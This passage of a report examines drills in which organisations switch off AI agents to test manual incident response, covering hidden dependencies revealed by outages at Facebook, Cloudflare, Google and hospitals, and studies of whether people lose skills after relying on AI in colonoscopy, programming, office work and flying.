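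### The payments firm's drill

The payments firm in the invented example holds its drill on a Tuesday morning, in a test environment that copies its production systems. The four engineers have known the date for two weeks. At 10:00, with the agents already off, an organiser changes a setting so that card payments start to fail.

An engineer recognises the problem at 10:04 and looks for the runbook. The search box returns an error because it sends every question to the AI model that the organisers have cut off. The runbooks are in an ordinary shared folder, where somebody finds the right one after nine minutes. Its first step is to search the logs for rejected payments, but it doesn't include the query. Only the agent has written log queries in recent months, so the engineers spend 15 minutes putting one together from the manual and an old chat message. They find the cause five minutes later,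 reverse the setting, check the service and finish at 10:47.

The firm also gives the same fault to four other engineers with the agents on.

| Stage | Agents off | Agents on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 min | 3 min | 1 min |
| Diagnosis | 29 min | 6 min | 23 min |
| Restoration | 14 min | 12 min | 2 min |
| **Total** | **47 min** | **21 min** | **26 min** |

The team met the 60-minute limit, so the drill did not refute the claim, though one pass is limited evidence about the next incident. The table shows that almost all the extra time went on diagnosis. Finding the runbook and writing the query took 24 of those 29 minutes, and both problems are easy to fix. The firm can add a plain index to the folder, keep offline copies and put tested queries in each runbook. It should then repeat the drill with different engineers, since these four now know where everything is.

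The firm's search box needed the agents, but the folder holding its runbooks didn't, so the firm might have thought it was already following AWS's advice on storage. The engineers discovered the problem with the search box by trying to find a runbook, which they might not have done in a tabletop exercise if the facilitator had handed out printed copies.

The 47 minutes also excludes the time engineers would need in a real outage to recognize that the agents had failed, because they knew from the start that the agents were off. If they had first waited through 5 minutes without any agents, AWS's example of a complete outage, they could have finished in 52 minutes. If they had waited for 15 minutes of high error rates, they could have taken 62 minutes and missed the limit. They would probably have done something useful while waiting, but the firm should either start a future drill without announcing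 that the agents have failed or set a shorter trigger for card payments.

### Widening the scope safely

Managers may object that a live drill can harm customers, and DiRT has caused accidental outages. DZone, citing a 2026 survey report by the monitoring company LogicMonitor, says that deliberate failure tests in production remain uncommon and that many organisations have little tolerance for them. Switching off the agents adds another risk, because a real incident could begin while they are off.

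The answer is to start where nothing can break and widen the scope only when the previous drill has gone well. The payments firm could do this in five steps:

1. Engineers talk through the loss of the agents at a tabletop.
2. They repair a deliberate fault in a test environment with the agents off.
3. They work a quiet shift in production with the agents off and no deliberate fault.
4. They handle a small, reversible fault in production that affects only internal users.
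5. They handle a larger fault, or a longer period without agents.

An even gentler exercise can come before the second step. In AWS's *Test onboarded workloads in Incident Detection and Response*, a customer books a one-hour window at least 48 hours ahead and triggers its own alarms by hand. AWS's responders then join the call. They have nothing to diagnose because nothing is broken, but the exercise shows whether the alert reaches people and whether they turn up.

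Google also started small, with DiRT tests that had to be safe and cause no disruption. Krishnan admits some weren't very useful, but they got teams used to taking part. The first major outage in a later exercise took down the servers that managed the company's source code. This exposed several critical functions that depended on those servers and had no copy elsewhere. After fixing those functions, the organisers moved on to a simulated earthquake that disconnected a data centre and then the headquarters campus.

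AWS asks for its full drills to take place outside production, but Krishnan points out that a test environment may have quite different settings from the real one. Its logins may also be different, and it rarely produces a normal day's alerts.

The third step is a good compromise because it takes place in production without breaking anything. If a real incident begins, the organisers can turn the agents back on, provided they chose a way of switching them off that can be reversed in minutes. A payments firm may reasonably decide never to interrupt real card payments on purpose. It can still find out on an ordinary weekday whether its engineers can log in to the real systems and keep up with the real alerts.

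## What do these drills uncover?

The search box that held up the payments firm's engineers was a hidden dependency, which is something the manual fallback needs but nobody has recorded. Often it is part of the system that has failed. At least seven kinds of hidden dependency could stop people from working without agents, and they need different repairs. For example, a printed runbook helps an engineer who can't find the instructions, but not one whose account can't open the logs.

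| Hidden dependency | What happens with the agents off | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Circular dependency | The repair tool needs the system that is broken | Outages and drills at large web companies |
| Access held only by agents | No person's account can read the log or make the change | Inferred from staff locked out of repair tools |
| Instructions or data behind AI | People can't find or read what they need | Inferred from documents lost in other outages |
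| Knowledge held by one person | That person is away | Google's drills |
| Too few people | Work arrives faster than people can do it | Hospitals without electronic records; inferred for agents |
| Context lost at handover | The agent's half-finished investigation disappears | Mostly inferred |
| A fallback that uses AI | The backup fails with the main tool | Inferred from backups that shared a weakness with the main system |

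Most of this evidence comes from older technology. *AI Interrupted*, a tabletop exercise that Holland & Knight advertised, could have added evidence about AI itself. Its host scheduled sessions for 2 April and 24 June 2026. According to Global Resilience Federation's *Operational Resilience Series* (2026), the June session aimed to expose "failure paths in AI workflows" and to test the minimum level of service that each organisation has to maintain. Neither the host nor the law firm seems to have published what participants found. Organisations have a reason to keep such findings private, since attackers could use a list of weaknesses. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) leaves out some details of an exercise at Ulm University Hospital in Germany for this reason.

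### Repair tools that need the broken system

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained that a routine maintenance command, meant to check capacity, had cut every connection in its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook runs DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. When these servers could no longer reach the data centres, they stopped advertising their location, as their designers intended, and nobody outside could find Facebook's sites.

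The engineers then found they couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate one kept for emergencies. Many of their investigation tools had also failed because they needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. They could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only once they were inside.

Data Center Knowledge (2016) traces Facebook's "storm" drills to Hurricane Sandy in 2012, after which the company's engineers wondered what would happen if they lost a whole data centre or region. In each drill, Facebook took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. This practice helped in 2021, when power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. Engineers who had practised this kind of restart brought the load back gradually,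 without another widespread failure. But no storm drill had taken the whole backbone offline. When a drill removes one region, the others keep running, along with any repair tools they host, so the engineers had practised the restart much more than regaining access.

Google has discovered similar loops in its DiRT exercises. During the simulated earthquake described in *Weathering the Unexpected*, some teams planned to move their services from the lost data centre to their own workstations. This failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters campus. The data-centre outage also broke the login systems in ways few people expected, and most teams couldn't get into their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the on-call work, but redirecting the alerts to them required a system the outage had affected.

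Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one test database, out of about a hundred databases, to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers stopped the test but couldn't reverse the change, because nobody had tried the reversal procedure in a test environment. They restored access by another method within an hour. Reviewers had examined the test thoroughly beforehand and thought its scope was small. Organisers who plan to revoke an agent's credentials should therefore practise restoring them first, preferably on an agent that does nothing important.

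Engineers can create new loops whenever they change the system, so finding a loop once is not enough. Meta built a framework called BellJar that runs infrastructure code under worst-case conditions to expose the dependencies that matter in a recovery (Meta, 2022). In a June 2026 account published by @Scale, Meta's engineers still describe a dependency that had "crept in" between two of their schedulers, the programs that assign jobs to machines. They noticed it after an incident. Real disasters also reveal things that drills miss. Krishnan, who ran DiRT, told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

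Agents can be part of a circular dependency in two ways. An incident agent that runs on the company's own servers may go down with them, when people want its help. And if engineers are used to asking one agent to restart another, they have no practised way to restart either when both fail.

### Cloudflare's emergency access

Cloudflare secures its own systems with the security products it sells. Its *Code Orange* (2025) describes two outages in which this slowed the repair. On 18 November 2025, when ChatGPT also went down, Cloudflare's network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, it failed for about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications it served. In both cases, a faulty configuration change spread across the network within seconds. Cloudflare's security systems then kept staff from using tools they needed to fix it, and some internal systems were also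 down.

Customers had a similar problem in November. Cloudflare's login page uses Turnstile, the company's own check that a visitor is not a bot, and Turnstile was down. Customers who were already logged in or had an API token could still change their settings, but everyone else was unable to log in when they most needed to make changes.

Cloudflare already had break-glass access, meaning emergency credentials or routes that work when the normal ones don't. But in its 2026 account of the repairs, the company acknowledged that only a handful of people could use it and that it opened only some of the tools. Engineers reviewed the tools they needed for monitoring systems, finding faults and making changes in production. They then built backup authorisation for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams practised first, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people took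 part in a drill for the whole engineering organisation. A new communications team also practised sending customers clear and regular updates.

Cloudflare made a serious effort and worked in a sensible order. It found the tools, built the routes, then had a large number of people use them. However, it mostly published the drill's size. It did not report how many people failed to get in, how long access took, which of the 18 routes they tried or what the company changed afterwards. The drill would have been worth holding even if 50 of the 200 people had failed, but customers would then draw a very different conclusion about the next outage. Cloudflare also doesn't mention whether the engineers had their AI tools that day.

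Giving more people emergency access increases the security risk, because each of them has an account that an attacker could steal and use to bypass the normal checks. Facebook thought its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. One way to limit the risk is to test the alert along with the access. In *Disaster Planning*, Robinson, Noonan and colleagues describe a DiRT exercise in which Google's engineers tried their break-glass credentials while the normal access-control services were down. The organisers involved the security team, which confirmed that the right alert fired and that the request was genuine. Attackers can also exploit real outages. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, reports that phishing messages offering password resets appeared within hours of a Microsoft outage in November 2026, which also affected parts of the console that administrators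 use.

### Access held only by agents

Cloudflare's engineers were supposed to have access to their tools, but the system that checked their access hindered them. At a company that uses agents, there could be no person with access at all. This is an inference from older failures, but ordinary good practice could cause it. For example, a company gives its agent its own account. The engineers stop logging in to the database because the agent does it for them, and a few months later a security review removes their unused permissions, leaving only the agent able to read the database.

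*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital drill in South Korea in which 60 staff worked through an outage with emergency software. The drill revealed gaps in the permissions that users had been given. A team that uses agents can run a similar test by listing the actions its agent performed last month and asking an engineer to do each kind once from their own account. The test doesn't require breaking anything, and a read-only version could take less than an hour.

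### Instructions or data that people reach only through AI

Any outage can make documents unreachable, and Robinson and colleagues and AWS both recommend keeping copies that will survive one. *When all computers shut down*, a study of a cyberattack on a general hospital, reports that staff lost emails and contact lists stored on the hospital's systems. The study's checklist includes blank paper records in every department and another way for managers to contact all the nurses and other staff.

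Instructions are easier to copy than data because they change more slowly. In Ulm, one intensive care unit kept its patients' data in an electronic system, so the planners decided to print the prescription plan every day. A morning printout is far better than nothing, but it will not include a dose that a doctor changes at noon.

AI agents could create a version of this problem even if no data is lost. Once an agent can query the raw logs in seconds, a team has little reason to maintain the dashboards that people used to read. During an agent outage, the logs would still be there, but nobody would have a usable view of them. The map of database problems that Microsoft's agent built would help engineers only if they could read it without the agent.

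### Knowledge or authority held by one person

In Google's earthquake exercise, a system for tracking business approvals moved successfully to another site but was useless there, because everyone who had to give the approvals was in Mountain View, which the organisers had cut off. Only those same people could change the list of approvers, so nobody elsewhere could take over.

A company may not notice this kind of dependency while the person is around. *Emergency Response* describes a configuration change that made nearly all of Google's externally facing systems crash repeatedly. Much of Google's troubleshooting and communication software depended on the jobs that were crashing. The engineer who had released the change happened to be following the company's chat channels, saw complaints about network access and reversed the change within five minutes. Google attributed the quick fix partly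 to luck. Its engineers also had working command-line tools and backup access, but Google concluded that they needed more practice using them.

Robinson and colleagues observe that response teams often rely on people who know the organisation well instead of following a set process. Agents may increase this reliance, because when they do most of the diagnosis, the few engineers who remember how to do it unaided become more important. A company may not know who those engineers are. The person who configured an agent may also be the only one who knows about a small job it does every night. A drill reveals both dependencies if the organisers leave those people out, as DiRT did with its experts.

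### More work than people can handle

Bae and colleagues cite a 20-year analysis of Dutch hospitals that found 39 IT outages that disrupted emergency care. Hospitals resolved 36 of them within hours. All 39 closed an emergency department, as expected from how the researchers selected them, and 69% also stopped operations in the operating theatres. In 44% of cases, the outage affected several hospital sites at once, so sending patients to the nearest alternative might not have worked.

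The Ulm exercise gives the clearest estimate of how much slower people are. Pfenninger and colleagues spent eight months finding out which processes needed IT and writing paper alternatives. On 17 May 2022, the hospital simulated the first 72 hours of a ransomware attack in three hours. The computing centre, radiology, pharmacy and clinical chemistry laboratory practised working without IT, while the hospital's emergency managers ran the response. One or two people from each area had helped plan the exercise, but the rest of the staff were unprepared.

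The researchers concluded that departments should expect their capacity to fall to between a third and a quarter of normal. This is a judgement based on the preparatory review, a questionnaire and the departments' written reports, not a count of patients treated. If a department kept accepting its usual work, it would end the three days with 48 hours' worth of work undone at a third of its normal capacity, or 54 hours' worth at a quarter.

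Before the preparation, only one of 60 units had a written plan for an IT outage. Afterwards 86.7% did, according to the paper, although its figures for each type of unit add up to 54 of 60, or 90%. Pfenninger and colleagues thought this preparation helped the hospital more than the exercise itself did. Staff still rated the hospital's readiness at only 34%, a figure the researchers converted from school grades and equivalent to about 4.3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The blood bank, which still worked mostly on paper, was the most resilient unit.

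The Korean drill had better results, but it was a much easier test of volume. Its 60 participants took seven simulated outpatients from registration to payment in 25 to 47 minutes each, while the hospital normally has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day. The participants had already been trained in the emergency software and sat together in one computer room. Bae and colleagues showed that the steps worked in the right order, but the drill could not show how long the queue would be on a normal day.

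A planned outage in a real hospital can have the same limitation. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes 90 minutes without the main system, starting at two in the morning. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but during the outage staff issued only 22 prescriptions through the emergency system. Carrying out a prescription took 18 minutes and 40 seconds on average. More than 15 minutes of that was spent on confirmation by a nurse and then verification by the department concerned. Those two steps would probably have become a bottleneck at midday, when many more prescriptions arrive.

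Many staff may never have practised working without their usual tools. *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform* reports a survey of a Kenyan hospital system. In it, 95.9% of respondents thought their training on the electronic records was adequate, but only 27.2% thought there were procedures for continuing to treat patients when the records were down.

None of these hospital exercises tested the loss of clinical AI separately. Ulm's radiology plan comes closest. The scanners would probably keep working, and doctors could read the images at the machine and write a short report. But the plan assumed the hospital would lose all the software that processes images after a scan, including programs that map blood flow in the brain after a stroke, measure narrowed arteries and help find abnormalities in the lungs. Doctors would have to do without those results or estimate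 some of them by eye.

For agents, we have to infer the effect of volume. If agents clear 400 alerts a day and a person needs ten minutes for each, a team without them would face about 67 hours of work a day, while four engineers on eight-hour shifts have only 32 hours. Even a team with perfect skills would fall behind on the first day unless it had already decided which alerts to ignore.

Google once had to replace automation with people on a large scale. A bug in the program that retires old servers sent machines at small sites all over the world to have their disks erased. The on-call engineers disabled the team's automation to stop the damage and moved traffic elsewhere within an hour. To rebuild the sites, engineers split into three groups, each handling one step of a manual process, and had most of the capacity back within three days. Staffing was only part of the bottleneck, because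 the installation system also couldn't set up thousands of machines at once, however many people were working.

### Context lost at handover

An agent that fails partway through an incident may already have restarted two of five servers and ruled out three explanations. The engineer who takes over sees some of the servers behaving oddly and has to work out what the agent did before diagnosing the problem. This is also an inference, although Anthropic's September warning about unsaved messages shows how the record of the agent's work could disappear.

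When people hand over an incident to another team, they can still answer questions about it. When Google was rebuilding its erased servers, the American engineers passed the work to colleagues in Europe, and Google later praised the communication between teams. An agent that has gone offline can't answer questions, so it needs to record its notes somewhere else as it works, preferably in the ordinary incident record. Robinson and colleagues advise engineers to take notes during an incident so they can later tell their own actions from traces left by an attacker. Such notes would also help separate an agent's changes from the original fault.

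A handover can also start late because people don't know what has failed. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), describe an unplanned eight-hour loss of electronic records in a London intensive care unit. The unit's fallback was a web chart on any networked computer if a server failed, or paper copies from designated computers attached to a printer if the network failed. The network was failing only in places and the hospital had no general plan, so staff took longer to work out which problem they had.

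It is even harder to notice when a tool keeps running but gives false information. Bae and colleagues cite a simulation in which 20 intensive care nurses at a German hospital worked with monitors that an imaginary attacker had tampered with. Only about 60% of them recognised that something was wrong with the equipment. Organisers who cut an agent off mid-investigation could test the handover by asking the engineers to write down what they think the agent had done, then comparing their answers with its log.

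### Fallbacks that use AI themselves

A backup doesn't help if it fails for the same reason as the main system. The London unit planned for this by keeping paper as well as a web chart, which was more convenient but needed the network. The Korean hospital's emergency prescriptions ran on its internal messaging system, and its drill assumed that messaging and the network would keep working. That assumption was reasonable for a failure of the records software but would have been wrong for a network outage.

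Systems that are independent of the main network can also become dependent on it later. At Ulm, about 170 emergency telephones would have kept working during the simulated attack because an outside company ran them, and so would the controls for heating and other building systems, which had their own computers. But the hospital planned to move those controls onto virtual servers in its main IT network, where they would fail with everything else. Somebody might make that change for good reasons, such as cost, without checking the emergency plan.

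The same thing could happen as companies add AI to tools that engineers regard as manual. For example, as part of its repairs after the two outages, Cloudflare wrote a set of engineering rules called the Codex, which records lessons that senior engineers knew but hadn't written down. AI agents check every code change against these rules and require an extra human review when a change may break one. This should prevent some outages, and it makes the company less dependent on a few experts. But an engineer fixing a fault by hand may have to change code, and Cloudflare doesn't explain what happens to an urgent change while the agents are unavailable. The process might let the change through unchecked, hold it until the agents return, or pass it to a person. A company with a similar process could find out what its own would do by switching off the agents and asking an engineer to submit a small,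 harmless change.

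## Do people lose the skills that manual response needs?

A team with working logins, readable runbooks and enough staff can still be unable to find the fault. Bainbridge predicted this would happen to people who spend years watching a machine do their work. Researchers have begun to test this by taking AI away from people who were used to it. Some groups did worse than before, or worse than people who never had AI, while others did as well or slightly better. There seems to be no such study of incident responders, so the evidence comes from doctors, programmers, office workers and pilots.

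### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Once installed, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

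The days with AI were chosen at random, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the tool was introduced, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for polyps. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

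*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published criticisms, adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument is only partly convincing, because one of those measures, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell by a fifth, about as much as the main measure, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

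On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they found before they had the tool. If lost skill is the only cause, the tool must have failed to make up for it. A change in the patients or the workload would explain both drops more simply, although only the drop on days without AI is statistically clear.

A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

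| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The inexperienced doctors' later figure is weak evidence of lasting learning, because the gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven had found polyps less often than the others from the start, and each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The lack of a significant decline is only partly reassuring, because the experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI and may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The margin of error for the experienced group is also wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

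Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days, so the effect may wear off once people stop using the tool. A drill without AI is closer to the Polish study, because responders give up their agents for one morning in the middle of months of using them. A six-week withdrawal would be closer to the Norwegian one, and people might recover during it if the effect does wear off.

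The question is far from settled even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### Learning to program with AI

Doctors with 28 years' experience learned their skill long before AI arrived, but newer engineers may never learn to work without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that used Trio, a Python library they hadn't used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% gap, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

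The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which ask why code fails and are the part of the quiz closest to incident response. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI had more errors to solve. Their median was three each, compared with one in the AI group.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

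The experiment took about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The results show that people can finish a task with AI but learn less than they would without it. They can't show whether engineers forget what they already knew. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents require even less from the user. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

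Their pilot studies also suggest that asking people not to use AI during a drill may not be enough. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

### Taking AI away from people at work

Studies of working adults have reached different results, partly because they removed different kinds of help. Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants with no technical background did data-science tasks with AI. The consultants did worse on the tasks once the AI was removed, and the researchers compared it to an exoskeleton. *Brainrot* (2026) gives the sample as almost 1,000 people from Boston Consulting Group. Because the consultants had never been data scientists, the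 result shows that doing tasks with AI for a while doesn't teach the underlying skill, but it provides little evidence about experts.

Customer-support staff did better, keeping part of their productivity gain during outages of their AI system, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skill. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a real agent outage, because nobody planned the interruptions. But support staff can learn good replies from the suggestions they read all day, while an engineer whose agent closes an alert overnight may never see how it did so.

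In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem in a reply to their boss, randomly assigning them to work with or without AI. Straight afterwards, everyone had to explain the root cause without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better. However, the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so some may have remembered what the AI told them. Cruces and colleagues treat it as a check on that task rather than a general test of skill.

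The evidence from a longer interruption is only qualitative. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users to keep a diary while they worked without language models for four days. Losing the models left gaps in their usual way of working, but doing the work themselves reminded some of them what they valued in their profession. The study had only ten participants, no comparison group and no scores, so it can't show whether anyone had become less skilled.

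People can also do worse after losing AI assistance when they haven't had time to forget any skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the final three problems. That group then solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had worked alone throughout. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that in experiments like this the assistant was available for only about ten minutes, and that people who had asked it for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints. Ten minutes is too short to forget how fractions work, so they probably tried less hard or had settled into a way of working that depended on the assistant.

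Good results with AI are also a poor guide to who will cope without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game better with AI but had no reliable advantage once it was gone. Those who did better with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). After the unassisted round, the AI group still rated their own success higher than the comparison group did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar overestimates with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Organisers who want to know which engineers can work manually should therefore watch them do it, rather than rely on how quickly they close incidents with an agent or how confident they feel.

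The available studies of incident response don't measure whether engineers lose their skills. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed eight on-call engineers through two eight-week phases, with an AI agent working on every incident in one of them. A third phase without the agent would have been a small version of the Norwegian study. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that far fewer network incidents needed human attention once agents were resolving them. This confirms that engineers get less practice at routine incidents, but it doesn't show that they have become worse at them.

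### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline cockpits have been automated for decades, so pilots give some idea of what happens to manual skills over a career. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator, switching off different automatic systems in turn. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

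The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) turned off, but nearly all could still follow a route without them. They made somewhat more errors in speed and altitude than the autopilot did, which the researchers described as rustiness.

The pilots did much worse on the mental tasks of flying. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. They could still operate the radios, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four never set the final course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing.

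Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that normally announces such failures. All 16 pilots noticed that the altimeter was wrong, but five didn't check it against the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

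Casner's team had no earlier scores for these pilots, so some might always have been poor navigators. But they describe a 1971 experiment that found a similar pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Hand-eye skills survived the break well, while memory for procedures and awareness of position deteriorated. Casner's team also asked their own pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Following the automation's work closely may therefore help to preserve the skill, or attentive people may navigate better in the first place.

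The hand-flying result offers engineers little reassurance, because incident response involves almost no hand-eye skill. Restarting a server takes a few keystrokes, but engineers have to know which server to restart, which explanations the evidence has ruled out and when to doubt a dashboard. Those skills are much closer to navigating or recognizing a faulty altimeter. Agents have also taken over diagnosis more completely than any other part of the job.

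### Four explanations for a poor result

In the payments firm's drill, engineers needed 15 minutes to write a log query. They might have written such queries easily a year ago and forgotten how (a decayed skill). They might have joined after the agents took over and never learned. They might write queries well but not know that a colleague renamed half the fields in March. Or they might have known everything they needed and lost time switching from one way of working to another. Each problem needs a different fix, and the total time doesn't show which one caused the delay.

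| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decayed skill | Repeat a task that the same person once did unaided, on a part of the system that hasn't changed | Slower or less accurate than their old record | Practice |
| Skill never learned | Compare people who joined before and after the agents | Only the newer people struggle | Teaching, starting with the basics |
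| Outdated knowledge | Hand over a current map of the system partway through | Work speeds up immediately | Better documents and more routine work on the system |
| Temporary cost of switching | Introduce a second fault of similar difficulty an hour later | The second repair is much faster, with no teaching in between | A warm-up, and extra time in the plan |

Suppose two of the four engineers joined before the agents and two after. An organiser gives them all the current list of log fields and asks for another query. The two who joined earlier now take 4 minutes, while the two who joined later still take 14. The earlier pair probably knew how to write a query but not what the fields were called, while the later pair need to be taught how to write one. With only two people in each group, the difference could easily be between individuals, so the firm should check the result with other engineers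 before drawing a conclusion.

The checks can also mislead, because a decayed skill may come back with an hour's practice. A faster second repair therefore doesn't prove that the first was slow only because of switching. Testing the same people again after a month of normal work with agents would help distinguish the two explanations. They should be as slow as they were the first time if switching caused the delay, but still somewhat faster if they had relearned a skill.

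The existing research covers these explanations unevenly. The programmers and the consultants never learned the skill. The pilots' poor navigation looks like skill decay. The results on fraction problems show that switching itself hurts performance, and the Norwegian results make this a more likely explanation for the Polish results too. None of the studies tests the effect of outdated knowledge. Unlike anatomy, a company's software changes within months, so Chapman's engineer with a six-month-old picture of the deployment pipeline could fail a drill without having lost any skill.

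Skill loss would be easier to measure with a record from before agents were adopted. A company that hasn't yet adopted an agent can run the drill first, and one that has can look up how long people took to fix similar incidents before then. A large company could also introduce a tool to teams in random order while testing how well people work without it, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes. It could then compare teams that already have the tool with teams still waiting for it in the same month. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from reduced effort, harder cases or a general trend.

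### Skills worth losing, and AI as a teacher

In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills rather than losing them. A doctor who trusts the tool to spot polyps can focus more on inspecting the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They compare this to calculators and autopilots, and say it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs proper trials.

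The letter is a good argument against preserving every skill, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue for software. But van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with it off, which amounts to a drill. The payments firm can make the same distinction. If its runbooks contain tested queries, engineers don't need to remember the query language. They still have to notice when the evidence contradicts their favourite theory, so the firm should have them keep practising that.

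AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. The sample was very small, though, and the Norwegian trainees kept no clear benefit. A lot seems to depend on whether the tool makes people think. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam results by 17% once the tutor was gone. In the coding experiment, programmers who asked for explanations learned much more than those who asked for fixes. An incident agent could make engineers guess the cause before it shows its diagnosis, but nobody has tested whether this would help them during an outage.

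| Task | Evidence of lost or missing skill | Evidence that people kept or gained skill |
|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps | Budzyń and colleagues: experienced doctors, between days with AI | Pedersen and colleagues: no significant loss after AI; Orzeszko and colleagues: trainees |
| Programming | Shen and Tamkin: an unfamiliar library | The few who asked for explanations in the same experiment |
| Office work | Consultants doing data science | Cruces and colleagues: one business problem; customer-support staff during outages |
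| Flying | Casner and colleagues: navigation and diagnosing failures | The same pilots: hand-flying |
| Incident response | None found | None found |

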